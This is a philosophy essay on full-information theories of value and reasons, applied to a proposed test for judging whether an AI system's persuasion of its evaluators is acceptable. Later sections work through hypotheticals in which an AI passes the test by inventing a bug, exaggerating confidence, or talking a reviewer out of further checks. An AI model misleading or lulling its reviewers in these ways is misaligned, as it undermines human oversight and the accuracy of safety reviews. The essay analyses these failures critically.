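# Objections to judging persuasion by what a fully informed person would conclude

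## What a full-information account says, and how it becomes a test of persuasion

In moral philosophy, a full-information account holds that a person's good, or her reasons for acting, depend on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and made no errors in reasoning. Philosophers and economists have worked on such accounts since the nineteenth century, mainly to explain how someone can get what she wants and be worse off for it. The idea is now also used to judge persuasion by AI systems, which explain and defend their own work to the people who check it. These explanations change what those people think. Some of this influence informs them, but some may mislead them. Under the test that a full-information account suggests, influence on a person is acceptable if it moves her towards the judgment she would reach with full information.

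### From actual to informed desires

Suppose a woman wants to drink from a glass that she thinks holds water, but it holds bleach. If she drinks, she satisfies her desire and poisons herself. This case, from a LessWrong post on idealised preferences co-written by crazy88, is a problem for the simplest theory connecting a person's good with her desires, on which whatever she wants is good for her. The usual source for that theory is Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that people call good whatever they desire. The woman would not have wanted to drink had she known what was in the glass, so the obvious repair is to look at what she would want if she knew.

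The woman wants what is in the glass only as a means of getting water, though, so a theorist could handle this case by keeping her actual desires and ignoring those that are only for means. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) gives a case that this reply doesn't handle. A man badly wants a slice of cherry pie for its own sake and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) points to another kind of error. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and yet would love it if he tried it. Ignoring some of his existing desires would not fix this error, because the problem is that he lacks a desire.

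Not every desire theorist appeals to informed desires. Heathwood's reply to the cherry pie case is that eating the pie is good in itself for the man who craves it but bad for him overall, because it frustrates his other desires, such as not to feel sick or to go on a hike. An advantage of this reply is that it does not require guessing whether he would still crave the pie if he knew about his allergy. It has more trouble with the pineapple case, unless the theorist also counts desires the person would acquire by tasting the pineapple. Most writers in this tradition did appeal to informed desires, and they disagreed mainly about what being informed involves.

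### What each formulation added

The first careful version is in Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* (1874). Sidgwick began from Hobbes and observed that the object of a desire is only an "apparent good", which may disappoint the person who gets it. He proposed that the desirable is what someone would desire if he had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. The forecast must be emotional because a man who drinks champagne that is sure to disagree with him already knows the consequences, but he still wants it because he doesn't feel them in advance.

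Sidgwick then turned from single objects of desire to a person's good on the whole, where consequences and side effects count too. He considered identifying it with what a man would seek if he foresaw and fully imagined everything that would follow from seeking it. But some conduct changes a person's desires so that he never regrets it, and he may live and die, in Sidgwick's phrase, as a "contented pig". On Sidgwick's revised account, a man's good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the consequences of every course open to him. This revision matters for persuasion because people who have been talked into a view are often happy with it afterwards, and on Sidgwick's reasoning their contentment does not show that the change was good for them. Although Sidgwick founded this tradition, he did not fully adopt the account himself. He allowed it as an "admissible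 interpretation" of the word "good" but preferred one that included a dictate of reason.

A century later, *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, a revision of the 1971 book) applied Sidgwick's idea to whole plans of life. The principles of rational choice rule out some plans and usually leave several, none better than the others. The rational plan for a person is the one among these that she would choose with full awareness of the relevant facts, after careful thought about the consequences. Rawls specified that she makes no errors of calculation or reasoning and is under no misconception about what she really wants. He also distinguished an objectively rational plan, which she would adopt with full information, from a subjectively rational plan, which is the best she can do with the information she has. Someone who follows a subjectively rational plan may fare badly without having done anything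 wrong. Similarly, a careful person's judgments can differ greatly from those she would make with full information, and she is not at fault for the difference.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), turned careful reflection into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly represents the relevant information to herself, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time, and her rational desires are the ones that survive this process. Brandt's version is more modest than Rawls's because it requires only available information, not complete knowledge.

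In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguishes a person's actual preferences, which appear in his choices and statements, from his informed preferences, which he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Where the two differ, Harsanyi considers the actual preference mistaken. For example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, which would do almost nothing for him, when medicine A is the best treatment. His actual preference is for B, and his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi also excluded preferences that come from compulsion or self-deception. He acknowledged that an informed preference is a theoretical construct that other people have to infer because nobody can observe it directly, a limitation that matters a good deal for evaluating AI.

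A person's actual self is the person as she is, and her informed self is the same person with full information and no errors in reasoning. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, changed the question from what the informed self wants for herself to what the informed self would want her actual self to want, if she were to find herself in the actual self's situation. He identified the person's good with the answer to this second question, an approach philosophers now call the advice model. His example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels wretched and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he can't tell from how he feels, and milk would make it worse. His informed self, "Lonnie-Plus", knows this. Lonnie-Plus also knows how unappealing Lonnie finds clear liquids, but would still want him to want them. Philosophers still debate Railton's version, which Zhuang (2025) recently attacked in *An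 Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*.

Together these additions require much more than the one fact the woman with the bleach needed. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds up a full-information theory one requirement at a time. The person it ends up describing has information about every life open to her, can understand all of it, has experienced all of those lives, and reasons without fault from her ends to the means.

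### A person's good, her reasons and her beliefs

Everything so far concerns what is good for someone. A theory of her reasons for action is different, although the two kinds of theory often look alike. A parent may have excellent reason to make a sacrifice for a child and be worse off for making it. Sobel lists Sidgwick, Brandt, Harsanyi, Rawls and Railton among those with full-information accounts of well-being, and separately lists Bernard Williams, Stephen Darwall, David Lewis and Michael Smith as giving comparable accounts of reasons. On the view Sobel finds natural, a person's well-being supplies an important part of her reasons but not all of them.

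A programmer's belief that a piece of code is safe to release is right or wrong regardless of what she wants. The classical accounts were not made to assess such beliefs, so using them to judge an AI system's influence on what she believes is an extension that needs its own defence.

The extension has a precedent in Railton's footnotes. He says he first got the idea of an informed person's wants from Richard Jeffrey's work on probability, and he draws a parallel with a sample of uranium. We can ask someone how likely the sample is to decay at a certain rate, and then ask what degree of belief she would have if she knew the laws of physics and all the relevant initial conditions. If her informed answer would be one fifth, Railton holds that the physical facts, rather than her answer, make the probability one fifth, and that they also explain why she would give that answer. This is weak support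 for a test of persuasion, since Railton offers it only as an analogy and on an assumption about rational belief that he rejects. But it does show that the idea of an informed judgment makes sense for beliefs as well as wants, and that such a judgment need not be certain.

AI researchers have also borrowed the idea. In a comment on crazy88's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about how to design beneficial AI, returned to the example of the glass of bleach. An AI system with an accurate model of the woman's decisions would predict that she will drink it. Yudkowsky suggested keeping her values in the model, replacing her beliefs with the system's better ones, and running the decision again, so that she gets water. His proposal is about how an AI system should act on someone's behalf, whereas a test of persuasion is about what the system does to her beliefs.

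### The informed-evaluator test

An evaluator is a person whose judgment of an AI system's output developers or users rely on to approve, reject, score or train it. The informed evaluator is her informed self: the same person, with full information and no errors in reasoning. Let J0 be the evaluator's judgment before the AI system influences her, J1 her judgment afterwards, and J* the judgment of the informed evaluator. The influence passes the informed-evaluator test if

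|J1 − J*| < |J0 − J*|

or in words, if she ends up closer to her fully informed judgment than she started.

Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether a software patch, a small change to an existing program, is safe to release. She gives it a 40% chance of being safe. An AI system then explains the test results to her, and she raises her estimate to 70%. If the patch is in fact safe, she would know this with full information, so J* is 100%. Her estimate started 60 percentage points from J* and ended 30 points away. The AI's influence passes the test, which only requires that she get closer to J*.

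This is one simple way of making the idea exact, but both the starting point and the measure of distance could be chosen differently. J0 is what the reviewer thought before the explanation. A stricter rule would use what she would have come to think without it, since another hour with the test results might have taken her to 90% on her own. As for distance, when J* is 100%, any move upwards is a move closer on every reasonable measure. When J* lies somewhere in between, as it does for the uranium, the result can depend on the measure. Suppose J* is 90% and an influence takes someone from 80% to 99%. In percentage points, the gap shrinks from 10 to 9, so the influence passes. In odds, she moves from 4:1 to 99:1 when the informed figure is 9:1, so her error grows from a factor of about two to a factor of eleven, and the influence fails. Anyone who cares about overconfidence, as presumably everyone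 does in safety reviews, has a reason to prefer odds.

A deeper choice is between two uses of J* in the test. In the defining use, the informed judgment makes an answer right, while in the evidential use it is a fallible sign of which answer is right. Sobel draws the same distinction when he says that, for a subjectivist about well-being, the right sort of desire has to ground the facts about a person's good and not merely track them. He reports a comparison from the philosopher David Enoch. People charge a watch's battery so that it will show the right time, but they would have no such reason if the time were whatever the watch showed.

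For the patch, the evidential use is clearly right. The code is safe or unsafe whatever anyone would conclude about it, and the informed reviewer's 100% follows from its being safe. In a case this easy, J* is unnecessary because one could measure the reviewer's distance from the facts directly. The defining use is more tempting when an evaluator says which of two drafts of a letter she prefers, because there may be no right answer beyond what she would prefer if she understood both properly. Many evaluations mix the two, as when someone scores an answer on both its accuracy and how helpful it is to her.

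How serious an objection is depends on whether the account is meant to define what is valuable or to help us find it out. As crazy88's post points out, a definition has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, whereas a method for finding out what is valuable can occasionally be wrong and still be worth using. One strange counterexample can therefore refute the definition, but a critic of the method has to show that it goes wrong often or in the cases that matter.

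Philosophers have raised three main objections to full-information accounts, and each also bears on the test. The first is that these accounts commit the conditional fallacy, the mistake of analysing a fact by asking what would hold under some condition when meeting that condition would itself change the fact. For example, a reviewer who knew everything might no longer need the explanation under review. The second is that full information would change the evaluator so much that her informed self would be a different person, with no special claim to speak for her. The third is that nobody could take in all the information, so there may be no judgment J* to be closer to.

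## Why informed judgment is thought to have authority

A theory of what is good for a person has to allow that she can be wrong about it. It should also avoid counting something as good for her if she wouldn't care about it however well she understood it. The simplest desire theory doesn't allow for error, since it counts drinking a glass of bleach as good for someone who wants to drink it without knowing what it is. A theory that gives everyone the same list of goods, such as health, knowledge and friendship, allows for error but may include things that some people would never care about. Full-information accounts are meant to avoid both problems. On these accounts, a person is wrong about what is good for her when her wants differ from those she would have if she knew more, so the standard that corrects her is still her own. This also makes the idea attractive for judging AI persuasion,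 because it offers a way to say that a system has misled someone without anyone else deciding what she ought to think.

### Correcting Lonnie without overruling him

Railton starts by comparing wants with tastes. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of facts about the sugar, her tongue and the circumstances. In the same way, she wants something because of facts about it, herself and her situation. But wants can come from ignorance or confusion, so Railton imagines an informed version of a person A, called A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of A's body, psychology, history and circumstances and of the relevant laws of nature. A's options can then be ranked by what A+ would want to want in A's place, and A's actual wants can match that ranking more or less closely.

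Railton holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who craves milk, because of ordinary facts about what milk and clear liquids would do to him, which tastes he has now and which he could acquire. These facts also explain why his informed self, Lonnie-Plus, would recommend clear liquids, but the recommendation itself doesn't make them good for him.

This use of informed judgment is partly evidential, because Lonnie-Plus is responding to facts that were there before anyone consulted him. But on Railton's account, Lonnie-Plus also helps define what Lonnie's good is, because many facts about Lonnie have nothing to do with his good, and the relevant ones are those that would move Lonnie-Plus.

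Railton adds a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same state as Lonnie but wants clear liquids, drinks them and feels better. Both men did what they wanted, but Tad did better because his wants matched his interests, whether he knew the treatment for dehydration or was just lucky. Convincing Lonnie that he needed milk would not have helped him, since the milk would still have made him worse. Similarly, an AI system can raise an evaluator's confidence in a verdict without improving the verdict, and a faulty patch will fail even if she was sure it was correct.

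People can also correct their wants without an informed adviser. In Railton's continuation of the story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels much worse. He then buys two bottles of 7-Up because he craves something familiar, and feels better within a few hours. After similar illnesses on later trips, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he feels this way, perhaps without ever learning why they help. Railton thinks people learn a good deal about their interests like this, but he doesn't think the process is reliable. Someone can live a normal life without discovering some of her most fundamental interests, and a culture can pass on harmful wants as well as useful ones. Lonnie also got his feedback quickly, whereas a reviewer who approves a patch with a rare fault may not hear about it for years, so she depends much more on what she knows when she decides.

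Lonnie-Plus bases his advice on Lonnie's own constitution and tastes, not on values foreign to him, so a traveller with a different constitution would get different advice. Railton accepts that, for some people, things others find repulsive may be part of their good. He would rather call such ends immoral than deny that they are good for those people.

The account also fits the way people doubt their own desires. Someone who wants a thing but wonders whether it is good for her usually suspects that she knows too little, or that a few striking features have captivated her. She would worry less if she learned that, fully informed, she would still want herself to want it, and more if she learned that she would not. Railton claims only that people are like this, not that logic requires it, and he allows that someone may keep a desire even after learning that she would not want herself to have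 it if she were fully informed.

Lonnie's case is easy because clear liquids are a means to health, which he already wants. Zhuang asks about things that are good for someone in themselves. Suppose that David, who is also miserable in a foreign country, wants to turn on the radio, although it has only boring news. He doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment, and listening to music would be good for him in itself. What explains why his informed self would want him to go to the festival?

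Zhuang considers and rejects three answers. If only the informed David can tell, Zhuang thinks the account is circular, because David's good rests on what David thinks is good. If the explanation is that David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind and is not independent of it, as Railton wanted. And if David would come to love music only with full information, it is unclear why this gives the actual David, who may feel nothing for music, any reason to go. The charge of circularity seems weak, since a definition can be sound even when observers can't work out what follows from it. The worry about acquired tastes is more serious. Sobel's defence of informed desires, discussed below, has to explain why wants that a person doesn't have should count as hers.

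### Lewis on imaginative acquaintance

David Lewis argued from the way people already decide what to value. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, a reprint of a 1989 paper) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. His main requirement is full imaginative acquaintance, meaning an accurate sense of what the thing would be like.

Suppose a woman is offered a job in a small town and doesn't know whether living there would be good for her. She might spend a week there in winter and talk to people who moved from the city. If the idea still appeals to her afterwards, she will trust its appeal more. Lewis argues, as Sobel reports him, that people generally behave this way when they are unsure, and that they are most willing to defer to desires in matters of taste, where it is unusually easy to become well acquainted with the options. People trust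 a desire more as the conditions in which it is formed approach full acquaintance, and on Lewis's account the desires someone would form with full acquaintance determine what is valuable.

Lewis asks for less than Railton does. His ideal valuer needs an accurate imagination but not every fact, since many facts make no difference to what an option would be like. An evaluator comparing two drafts of a letter could get fairly close to Lewis's ideal by reading both slowly, but nobody could get close to being Railton's A+.

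People trust their desires more as they become better informed, but this may not show that informed desires make things valuable. People also trust their eyes more as they walk towards a distant building, because the building has a shape of its own that they can see better from nearby. If they trust informed desires for the same reason, those desires are good evidence of what is valuable but don't make it valuable.

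### Enoch's challenge

David Enoch developed this worry into a general objection in his 2005 paper "Why Idealize?". Idealizing a desire means replacing what someone wants with what she would want under better conditions. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that informed desires always give the right answers about what is good for people. He then asks why a theorist who believes that desires make things good should appeal to informed desires rather than actual ones.

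One objection compares desires to a watch. People have reason to improve a watch only because the time does not depend on it. Similarly, informing people before consulting their desires makes sense if desires detect what is good. But a theorist who defines the good by desire denies that there is any independent good to detect, so there seems to be nothing that informed desires could detect more accurately.

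If the theorist sticks to actual desires, her theory will be wrong about the bleach and the pineapple. She can move to informed desires instead, but then she seems to rely on an independent truth about what is good, which she set out to avoid.

Enoch then considers another possible reason to idealize, that it gives the right answers. He argues that a theory needs more than this in its favour, because any number of theories could be constructed to do the same. He thinks it is ad hoc to start from actual desires and add information wherever the results look wrong.

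Lewis also appeals to ordinary practice, and Enoch doesn't deny that people trust their desires more as they become better acquainted with the options. But he thinks ordinary people are realists about value, who assume that some things are good independently of anyone's attitudes. Even if this assumption is false, it would still best explain why they seek acquaintance. If so, the practice supports only the use of informed desires as evidence of what is good.

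Enoch exempts revisionary theorists, who hold that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer a replacement that keeps what is worth keeping. They don't claim to describe what people already mean, so people's realism about value is no objection to their theories. Sobel remarks that this exemption considerably weakens Enoch's conclusion, because Brandt, Lewis, Williams and Railton all offered their accounts in this spirit.

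The informed-evaluator test would presumably qualify for the exemption too, because a developer who adopts it is choosing a rule about which influence to allow, not analysing what people mean by "acceptable". But she still has to explain why the judgments people make with more information should be the standard, and the exemption doesn't help her do that.

### What information is for

Sobel thinks that Enoch overlooked the obvious reason to idealize, which is that information shows a person what her options are really like. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would have him cleanse his palate between flavours, make sure he is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that lingering toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. The tester can do all this double-blind, and she can defend every step without assuming that some flavour is already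 the right answer.

On this view, the independent fact that the procedure is meant to get right is what eating each flavour would be like for him, not which flavour is best. Sobel argues that a full-information account likewise gives people an accurate picture of the lives open to them, and that their desires then determine which of those lives is better.

Sobel connects this with what it is to want something. The woman with the bleach wanted what was in the glass only as she falsely imagined it. In Sobel's sense, a desire is not really for its object if the person would lose the desire once she understood the object accurately. This is why people say afterwards that they never "really" wanted the thing. If a person's good depends on what she wants, it is reasonable to give more weight to desires that respond to the option as it is. The desire theory can supply this reason without an independent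 list of goods.

Sobel also doubts that anyone adopted these accounts to rig the results. Critics often complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want, and a theorist who wanted to guarantee certain answers would be unlikely to choose a standard that is so hard to apply.

An anonymous referee pointed out a weakness in the ice cream example. Perhaps the taster wanted the most enjoyable flavour all along, and tasting only told him which one that was. The information would then have identified a means to an end he already had, and his enjoyment would be an independent fact for the procedure to track, like the time. Sobel answers that Enoch can't make this objection, because Enoch demands the same kind of justification from theories that use information only to identify means. That reply works against Enoch, but someone who doesn't share his view could still make the objection.

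Enoch also argued that desire theorists should prefer actual desires by default. They tied a person's good to her desires to connect it with her as she is, and a desire she doesn't have seems to lose that connection. This is close to Zhuang's worry about David and the festival. Sobel replies that if he would love butter pecan ice cream once he tried it, then it suits him now, even though he has no desire for it. People who ask locals where to eat don't find the resulting desires threateningly alien. People also feel alienated from some of their actual desires, so counting all of those would be a poor way to keep a person's good connected with her.

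These examples are convincing partly because tasting butter pecan changes a person so little. It's much less obvious that the same reply covers someone who has learned everything. Sobel's rationale also depends on an informed person being able to get an accurate picture of all her options, and he had himself questioned in 1994 whether that was possible. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, has argued that both the critics and the defenders overlook that idealization can play very different roles in such theories.

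### Facts and preferences in evaluation

For factual questions, the test doesn't depend on how this argument is resolved. If the question is whether a patch is safe, developers have reason to inform the reviewer because information can make the verdict more accurate, just as charging a watch helps it keep time. They can measure which kinds of information improve accuracy by giving reviewers patches with known faults. If reviewers who spend an hour with an AI system's explanations are less accurate than reviewers who see only the test results, the explanations have made their judgment worse, even if every sentence in them was true.

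When the question is which of two drafts of a letter an evaluator prefers, the test needs something like Sobel's rationale, and his tasting procedure applies fairly directly. The evaluator should read both drafts in full, while she is fresh and without knowing which system wrote which, and the order should vary between evaluators. An AI system's comments are acceptable if they help her see what each draft is like. If a summary makes one draft sound warmer than it is, her preference is based on a mistaken impression of that draft. Telling her that most people chose the other draft is harder to justify on Sobel's grounds, because it doesn't help her understand what either draft is like to read, though it would be relevant if she wanted to know how recipients would react.

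The two kinds of question also differ in how mistakes can be discovered. A developer can run the code and learn that even a well-informed reviewer was wrong. But if the evaluator's informed preference is what makes one draft better, there is no similar test, and others can only examine how she formed that preference. This is a reason to be stricter about procedure when evaluators judge by preference, even though the stakes are often lower. It is also a reason to have them score accuracy and appeal separately, since a single score hides which kind of mistake an AI system's influence has caused.

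It is less clear which rationale applies to moral questions, such as whether an answer treats a political group fairly. If fairness is independent of what anyone thinks, an evaluator's informed judgment is evidence of it, though she has no obvious way to check that judgment as she could check code by running it. If fairness depends on people's informed attitudes, the test must rely on Sobel's rationale, which has less support here. Sobel grants that a desire-based account is far more contentious outside matters of taste, and he uses the ice cream case only to show that a procedure can be well motivated without aiming at a known answer.

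### Informed preferences as a goal for AI

Work on AI has mostly used informed preferences to answer a different question, namely what AI systems should aim at. An early example is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares six possible aims: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences as revealed by behaviour, informed preferences, and interests, as well as moral values.

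Gabriel, who works at the AI company DeepMind, turns to informed preferences because of problems with revealed ones. People choose things that harm them, for example through ignorance or addiction. They have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious. They also adapt to deprivation, so someone who has had few opportunities may want little and believe she is entitled to no more. An AI system that served these preferences would also serve the mistakes and injustice behind them. Gabriel therefore considers a system that does what a person would want it to do if she were rational and informed. This would avoid many errors that come from limited information and poor reasoning, and might come closer to what she really wants.

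Gabriel goes further, because information corrects only some of these faults. It could correct the deprived person's belief about what she is entitled to. But he follows David Hume in holding that someone with full information and sound reasoning about means could still have any end, including harming herself or others. A malicious person who learns more may become better at hurting people. The informed-evaluator test has the same limit. If an evaluator would approve cruel answers even with full information, an AI system that moved her towards approving them would pass.

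Gabriel also points out that a developer who wants to use informed preferences has to apply a "corrective lens" to the preferences she observes. For judging persuasion, it matters a great deal who applies it. An AI system that estimates what an evaluator would conclude with full information, and treats that estimate as permission to influence her, can justify nearly anything on the grounds that she would agree if she had the same information. The case for informed judgment doesn't support this. Railton and Sobel give reasons to respect what a person would want if she were informed, but another party's guess about that can be wrong or self-serving. Railton expects people to judge their own interests better than third parties do, other things being equal.

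Gabriel prefers to align AI with principles, and he thinks the main task is to find fair ones that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. People would be reflecting on general rules for AI systems, which they can do with roughly the information they have. Unlike the informed-evaluator test, this wouldn't require them to know what a fully informed person would say about each patch or letter.

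## The conditional fallacy: when being informed changes the answer

Even if someone could work out what a fully informed person would conclude, that conclusion might be wrong for a person who lacks the information. A theory that overlooks this commits the conditional fallacy, which Robert Shope named in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978).

Shope was writing about a very common kind of philosophical analysis, in which a philosopher tries to explain a fact F by proposing that F holds if and only if a result R would follow under a condition C. The proposal goes wrong if bringing about C would itself change F, or would affect R in a way unrelated to F.

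Southwood, in *Contractualism for Us as We Are*, illustrates the mistake with G. E. Moore's 1912 analysis of ability, which holds that a person is able to do something if she would do it if she chose to. Southwood applies it to Susan Wolf's example of a woman who is attacked on a dark street and is too frightened even to consider screaming. She would have screamed if she had chosen to, so Moore's analysis implies that she is able to scream. But she could have made that choice only if she had been less frightened, and as things are she seems unable to scream.

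For full-information accounts, C is full information and faultless reasoning. These accounts can therefore go wrong when something is true of a person because she is ignorant or reasons badly. They may leave out a reason she has, or attribute to her one that only her informed self has. For instance, her informed self would correctly believe "I am fully informed", but it would be absurd to conclude that she should believe it too.

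### Reasons that an informed person lacks

Suppose Ann wants to see a film tonight and doesn't know when it starts. She has a reason to look up the times. Her informed self already knows them and has no desire to look them up, so if Ann's reasons depend on what her informed self would want to do, she has no reason to look them up either. Robertson (2003), in *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, gives a similar case, in which a man's ignorance of something gives him a reason to go to the library. Such reasons are common, since people often look things up, ask around and get second opinions, which they wouldn't need to do if they were fully informed.

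In *Internal Reasons and the Conditional Fallacy* (1999), Robert Johnson describes a man who falsely believes that he is James Bond, and so has a good reason to see a psychiatrist. If he were fully informed and rational, he would know that he isn't James Bond and wouldn't need a psychiatrist. Ann can notice that she doesn't know the times and look them up for that reason. It is harder to see how Johnson's man could act on his reason, because if he fully recognised that he was deluded, he would no longer believe that he was James Bond.

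Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, called a reason fragile if the actual person has it but the informed self lacks it. His example is a food with such a peculiar taste that people who have tried it are glad they did and never want to try it again. Someone who has never tasted it has a reason to try it, which they lose once they have tasted it. Despite such cases, Sobel kept desire-based accounts and concluded that the best of them consult the informed self as an adviser.

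### How far the problem extends

The same trouble appears in parts of philosophy unrelated to what people want. On the obvious account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. But suppose a guardian angel would harden a particular glass just before any blow. The glass is fragile now, although it wouldn't break. Or suppose a device attached to a dead wire makes it live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire would carry current when touched, but it isn't live beforehand. David Lewis discussed such cases in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). His remedy was to ask whether the glass would break if something struck it while it kept the underlying property that makes it fragile. Repairs to full-information accounts similarly hold some features of the actual person fixed, and much of the difficulty is in deciding which.

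A case closer to the informed-evaluator test comes from the theory of truth. Antirealists typically define truth as what a rational enquirer would believe if she were suitably informed. Moretti and Girard, in *Antirealism and the conditional fallacy*, describe odd results that seem to follow, such as that a rational enquirer necessarily exists. Roughly, the argument starts from the claim that there is no informed enquirer. If there were one, she would know that she existed, so she would not believe the claim. By the definition, then, the claim can never be true, and there must always be an informed enquirer. Defining a word can't prove that such a person exists, so something has gone wrong. The defining use of the informed-evaluator test is open to the same argument, because it also defines the right answer as what an informed person would judge.

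Dever, Bonevac and Sosa (2006), in *The conditional fallacy*, deny that such counterexamples provide a general recipe for refuting analyses in terms of what would happen under some condition. They suggest that the counterexamples depend partly on disputed rules of inference about conditionals, so an analysis that used a different kind of conditional might escape them. A critic therefore has to look at each analysis separately and ask whether becoming informed would change the fact in question. Often it wouldn't. For example, a reviewer doesn't alter the code in a patch by reading everything about it.

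### The reviewer who should run another check

The examples that follow extend the argument of Shope, Johnson and the others to people who check AI systems. The original argument was not about such people, and the examples are new here.

Suppose a reviewer thinks a patch is 70% likely to be safe and is 80% confident that she should run another check, which would take an hour. Her informed self already knows what the check would find and sees no point in running it, so J* for the judgment "I should run another check" is 0%. An AI system now tells the reviewer that the existing tests are enough, and her confidence that she should run the check falls to 20%. She has moved closer to J*, so the influence passes the informed-evaluator test. It would pass even if the patch were unsafe and the check would have exposed the fault.

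The beliefs "I should be unsure whether this patch is safe" and "This patch may have faults that I don't know about" are also true of the reviewer but false of her informed self. They are among the most useful things a reviewer can believe, yet an AI system that made its evaluators complacent by talking them out of such beliefs would pass the test.

Ratings of helpfulness have the same problem. An evaluator who doesn't know what a piece of code does may find a step-by-step explanation very helpful. Her informed self would learn nothing from it and might find it tedious. Suppose she starts out thinking the explanation is helpful, and an AI system persuades her that it is a waste of time. Her opinion is now closer to her informed self's, but further from the right answer about what helps her.

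### An honest explanation that fails

Suppose a patch has a fault that none of the available tests reveals. The evidence supports a 70% chance that the patch is safe, but it is unsafe, so J* is 0%. The reviewer starts at 40% because she has misread one of the test results. The AI system explains the result correctly, and she moves to the 70% that the evidence supports. Her distance from J* has grown from 40 percentage points to 70, so the honest explanation fails the J* test.

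Now suppose the system falsely tells her that the patch mishandles dates in leap years, and she drops to 10%. Her distance from J* shrinks from 40 points to 10, so the lie passes the test. This can happen even if the system has no evidence that the patch is unsafe. A system that invented a bug in every patch would pass whenever a patch happened to be faulty for some other reason.

A defender of the test could call this bad luck. If the evidence is a reliable guide, about seventy in a hundred patches with results like these are safe, so honest explanations would move the reviewer in the right direction seventy times, and invented bugs would do so only thirty times. That is a fair reply for a developer comparing systems over many cases. But a system that exaggerated the results and made her 99% confident that the patch was safe would also pass seventy times, so counting passes does not distinguish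 honest explanations from exaggerated ones. Another measure of distance, such as a scoring rule for probabilistic beliefs, could penalise the exaggeration on average, but inventing bugs would still score better than honesty whenever the patch was unsafe.

The conditional fallacy explains the error. The informed reviewer is right about whether the patch is safe, but her answer doesn't settle how confident the actual reviewer should be, because that depends on the actual reviewer's evidence. That evidence supports 70% confidence, while full information would support 0%. Giving the reviewer full information therefore changes the level of confidence that the test was meant to identify.

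### Asking the informed self for advice

The standard repair is the advice model, which Railton used for Lonnie and Michael Smith later developed as an account of reasons. Southwood contrasts it with the example model using A*, a fully informed and fully rational version of A. On the example model, A ought to do something if and only if A* would want to do it herself. On the advice model, A ought to do it if and only if A* would want A, as she actually is, to do it.

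Smith adapts a case from Gary Watson in which a squash player has just suffered a humiliating defeat. She is so angry that if she tries to shake her opponent's hand, she will hit her opponent in the face. Her rational self would be a better loser and would want to shake hands, so on the example model she should go over and do so. On the advice model, her rational self takes her temper into account and wants her to walk off the court and calm down, which is clearly the better answer.

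The advice model also gives the right result for the man who thinks he is James Bond, since his rational self would want him to see a psychiatrist. And an informed reviewer who considers the actual reviewer's situation can see faults the actual reviewer has missed.

It does less well with precautions. Suppose the patch is safe. The informed reviewer knows that another check would find nothing and waste an hour, so she would want the actual reviewer to skip it. But a reviewer who thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious fault, and can rule it out in an hour, should run the check. An adviser who knows the outcome has no reason to recommend a precaution that won't be needed.

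The advice model doesn't solve the case of the invented bug either. Suppose the reviewer approves any patch that she thinks is more likely safe than not. Her informed self knows that this patch is unsafe and wants her to reject it. She would approve it after hearing the honest explanation but reject it after hearing the lie, so her informed self may welcome the lie. Her informed self might still object, either because she cares a great deal about not being deceived or because she foresees that the actual reviewer will look for the leap-year bug, fail to find it and trust the patch more. But the advice model doesn't require her to object, and many decent people would prefer the lie if the fault could kill someone.

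The advice model handles the squash player's case well because the adviser works around a temper the player can't control. The same feature makes the model dangerous here, because she may also work around the reviewer's inability to see the fault, and a false belief may be the easiest way to do that.

Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, asks which parts of a person's psychology the adviser should treat as fixed. Tubert answers that the adviser should consider what the person is capable of and any desires that don't rest on other desires, such as a sudden craving for pickles. The adviser can disregard a desire that rests on a mistake, such as wanting to drink from a glass of petrol believing it is gin.

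It isn't obvious how to extend this to a reviewer's lack of evidence. If the adviser treats that lack as a mistake to correct, she will rely on facts that only she knows and advise the reviewer to skip every check that would find nothing. If she treats it as fixed and advises only from the reviewer's evidence, she will recommend 70%. That is the right answer, but a sensible colleague with the same test results could have given it without her extra knowledge.

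### Making allowances for real people

Southwood faces a similar choice in moral theory. Contractualists hold that morality, or part of it, depends on what people would agree to in some special situation. In Southwood's version, people deliberate together perfectly and agree on a common code to live by. These deliberators would probably agree to resolve their disagreements by long, inclusive and perfectly rational discussion. Real people often don't have time for that, and when they try it, the loudest person may win. Yet if morality depends on the code that perfect deliberators would choose for themselves, real people are obliged to resolve their disagreements this way anyway.

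Southwood therefore adapts the advice model so that the perfect deliberators choose principles suited to real people. One person can want another to live by a principle but can't agree to it for her, so Southwood makes the agreement conditional. The deliberators decide how they themselves will live if they have our characteristics and circumstances, much as someone might decide on Friday to take ibuprofen if she drinks too much on Saturday.

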